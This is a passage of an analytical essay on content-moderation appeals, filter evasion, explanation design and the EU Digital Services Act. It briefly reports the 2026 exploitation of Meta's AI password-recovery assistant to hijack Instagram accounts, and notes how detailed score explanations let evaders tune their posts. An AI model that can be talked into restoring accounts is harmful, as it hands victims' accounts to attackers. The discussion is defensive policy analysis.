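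An appeal also gives evaders another try for little effort. If reviewers wrongly restore 5% of the 300 correctly removed posts in the example, 15 violations return with the platform's approval. Mass filing can make this worse by leaving reviewers less time for each appeal, and it can make honest users wait longer. The Digital Services Act allows platforms, after a warning, to stop handling complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones. Losing several appeals shouldn't be enough to justify this, because a nurse whose posts keep triggering the same faulty filter may lose several too. It is safer to group similar appeals, so that a reviewer can decide 1,000 appeals about the same image together. Grouping also makes a mistaken list entry easy to notice.

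Explaining a removal is harder, because the honest member and the evader receive the same explanation. The forum could give several explanations for removing the picnic post.

| Explanation | What an honest member can do with it | What an evader learns |
|---|---|---|
| The post broke the rules | Guess | The post failed |
| The moderator read "the picnic" as the hero's death | Explain that she meant lunch | The moderators know the code |
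| The word "picnic" raised the post's score from 0.40 to 0.97, and the limit is 0.95 | Explain that she meant lunch | Which word to change, and how far the score has to fall |

The second explanation is the best of these. The third gives the honest member no more useful information, but it lets an evader measure progress between attempts. Article 17 requires the facts and the rule behind a decision, but not a score or a threshold. The second explanation's drawback is that the group will now invent a new code, though they would probably have done so anyway once their posts kept disappearing.

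In the 2026 Instagram breach, hackers exploited an AI support tool that resets passwords for people locked out of their accounts. Teiss' *Hackers exploited Instagram's AI-assisted password recovery tool to hijack over 20k accounts* confirms this from Meta's filing with the state of Maine. In *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit*, Apostol dates the start of the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. Meta then shut the tool down.

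Account recovery resembles an appeal in that both let someone undo a platform's restriction by making a convincing request. Meta had promised that its AI assistant would make recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. An AI that handles appeals should be able to collect evidence and explain a decision, but it shouldn't restore an account or change its contact details until a separate check has confirmed who is asking.

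### The case for accountability and its price

York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argue that accountability has to catch up with automated moderation. They want companies to plan for mistakes because no system will be perfectly accurate. EFF's eight recommendations include using automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, disclosing when it is used, and auditing it for bias. Users should be able to add context to their appeals, and a person should decide those appeals promptly. EFF also opposes laws that force platforms to automate.

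EFF is particularly concerned about people who post in languages that the systems handle badly. It cites leaked Meta documents showing that software meant to find terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". The figure is old, and it is unclear whether it means 77 percent of Arabic removals or of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which would be far worse. The argument doesn't depend on the figure, though, because if mistakes are concentrated in a few groups, those groups can face high error rates even when the average is low, and an appeal may be their only remedy.

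The main objection is the amount of work involved. In Checkstep's *Who watches the automated watchmen*, a former member of Meta's adult nudity team recalls more than a million reported items a day and concludes that the work had to be automated. Checkstep sells moderation technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the writer still thinks EFF's requests for transparency and appeals are valid, and appeals involve much less work than first decisions.

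If a person spent two minutes on each of TikTok's 15.4 million complaints, the work would take roughly 514,000 hours. At 900 working hours per person in half a year, TikTok would need about 570 reviewers for its EU users. That would be expensive but possible for a company that put more than 400 moderation jobs at risk in London alone. At ten minutes per complaint, it would need almost 2,900 reviewers, so the number needed depends heavily on how carefully people review.

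Outside review costs more per case, and the way platforms pay for it may affect its quality. Sullivan and colleagues point out that platforms currently pay the certified bodies whether the platforms win or lose. They argue that this rewards bodies for handling more cases instead of handling them well, and ask for research before the flaw does serious damage. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a service launched in September, says platforms will pay when it rules against them. But a body paid only when platforms lose would have a reason to rule against them. A fixed annual fee, with outside checks on a sample of decisions, would avoid both incentives.

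Speed is a better reason to use AI. A news post restored after 65 days has lost most of its readers, and a scam that stays up that long may have done all its damage. An AI could read an appeal within seconds and restore posts where the mistake is obvious. The Digital Services Act complicates this by requiring a person to be involved in deciding a complaint, even when the user wins. But platforms can correct mistakes without waiting for complaints. Meta says it also restores content when it finds its own mistakes, so an AI could look for similar errors after each successful appeal.

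An AI that restores posts needs to rely on things it can check, such as whether an image matches a list entry that the platform has since corrected. If it restores posts because the user's explanation sounds convincing, evaders will write convincing explanations. People should decide the appeals that depend on context, especially those the AI would reject, because a wrongly rejected user may have no other way to appeal.

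Platforms also cite confidentiality as a reason to share less. When Appeals Centre Europe complained that YouTube wasn't sending it content, YouTube replied that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. They have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first cases. A confidential arrangement like this can also protect detection methods, since an outside reviewer can see the evidence behind a ban without the banned user learning how the platform found it.
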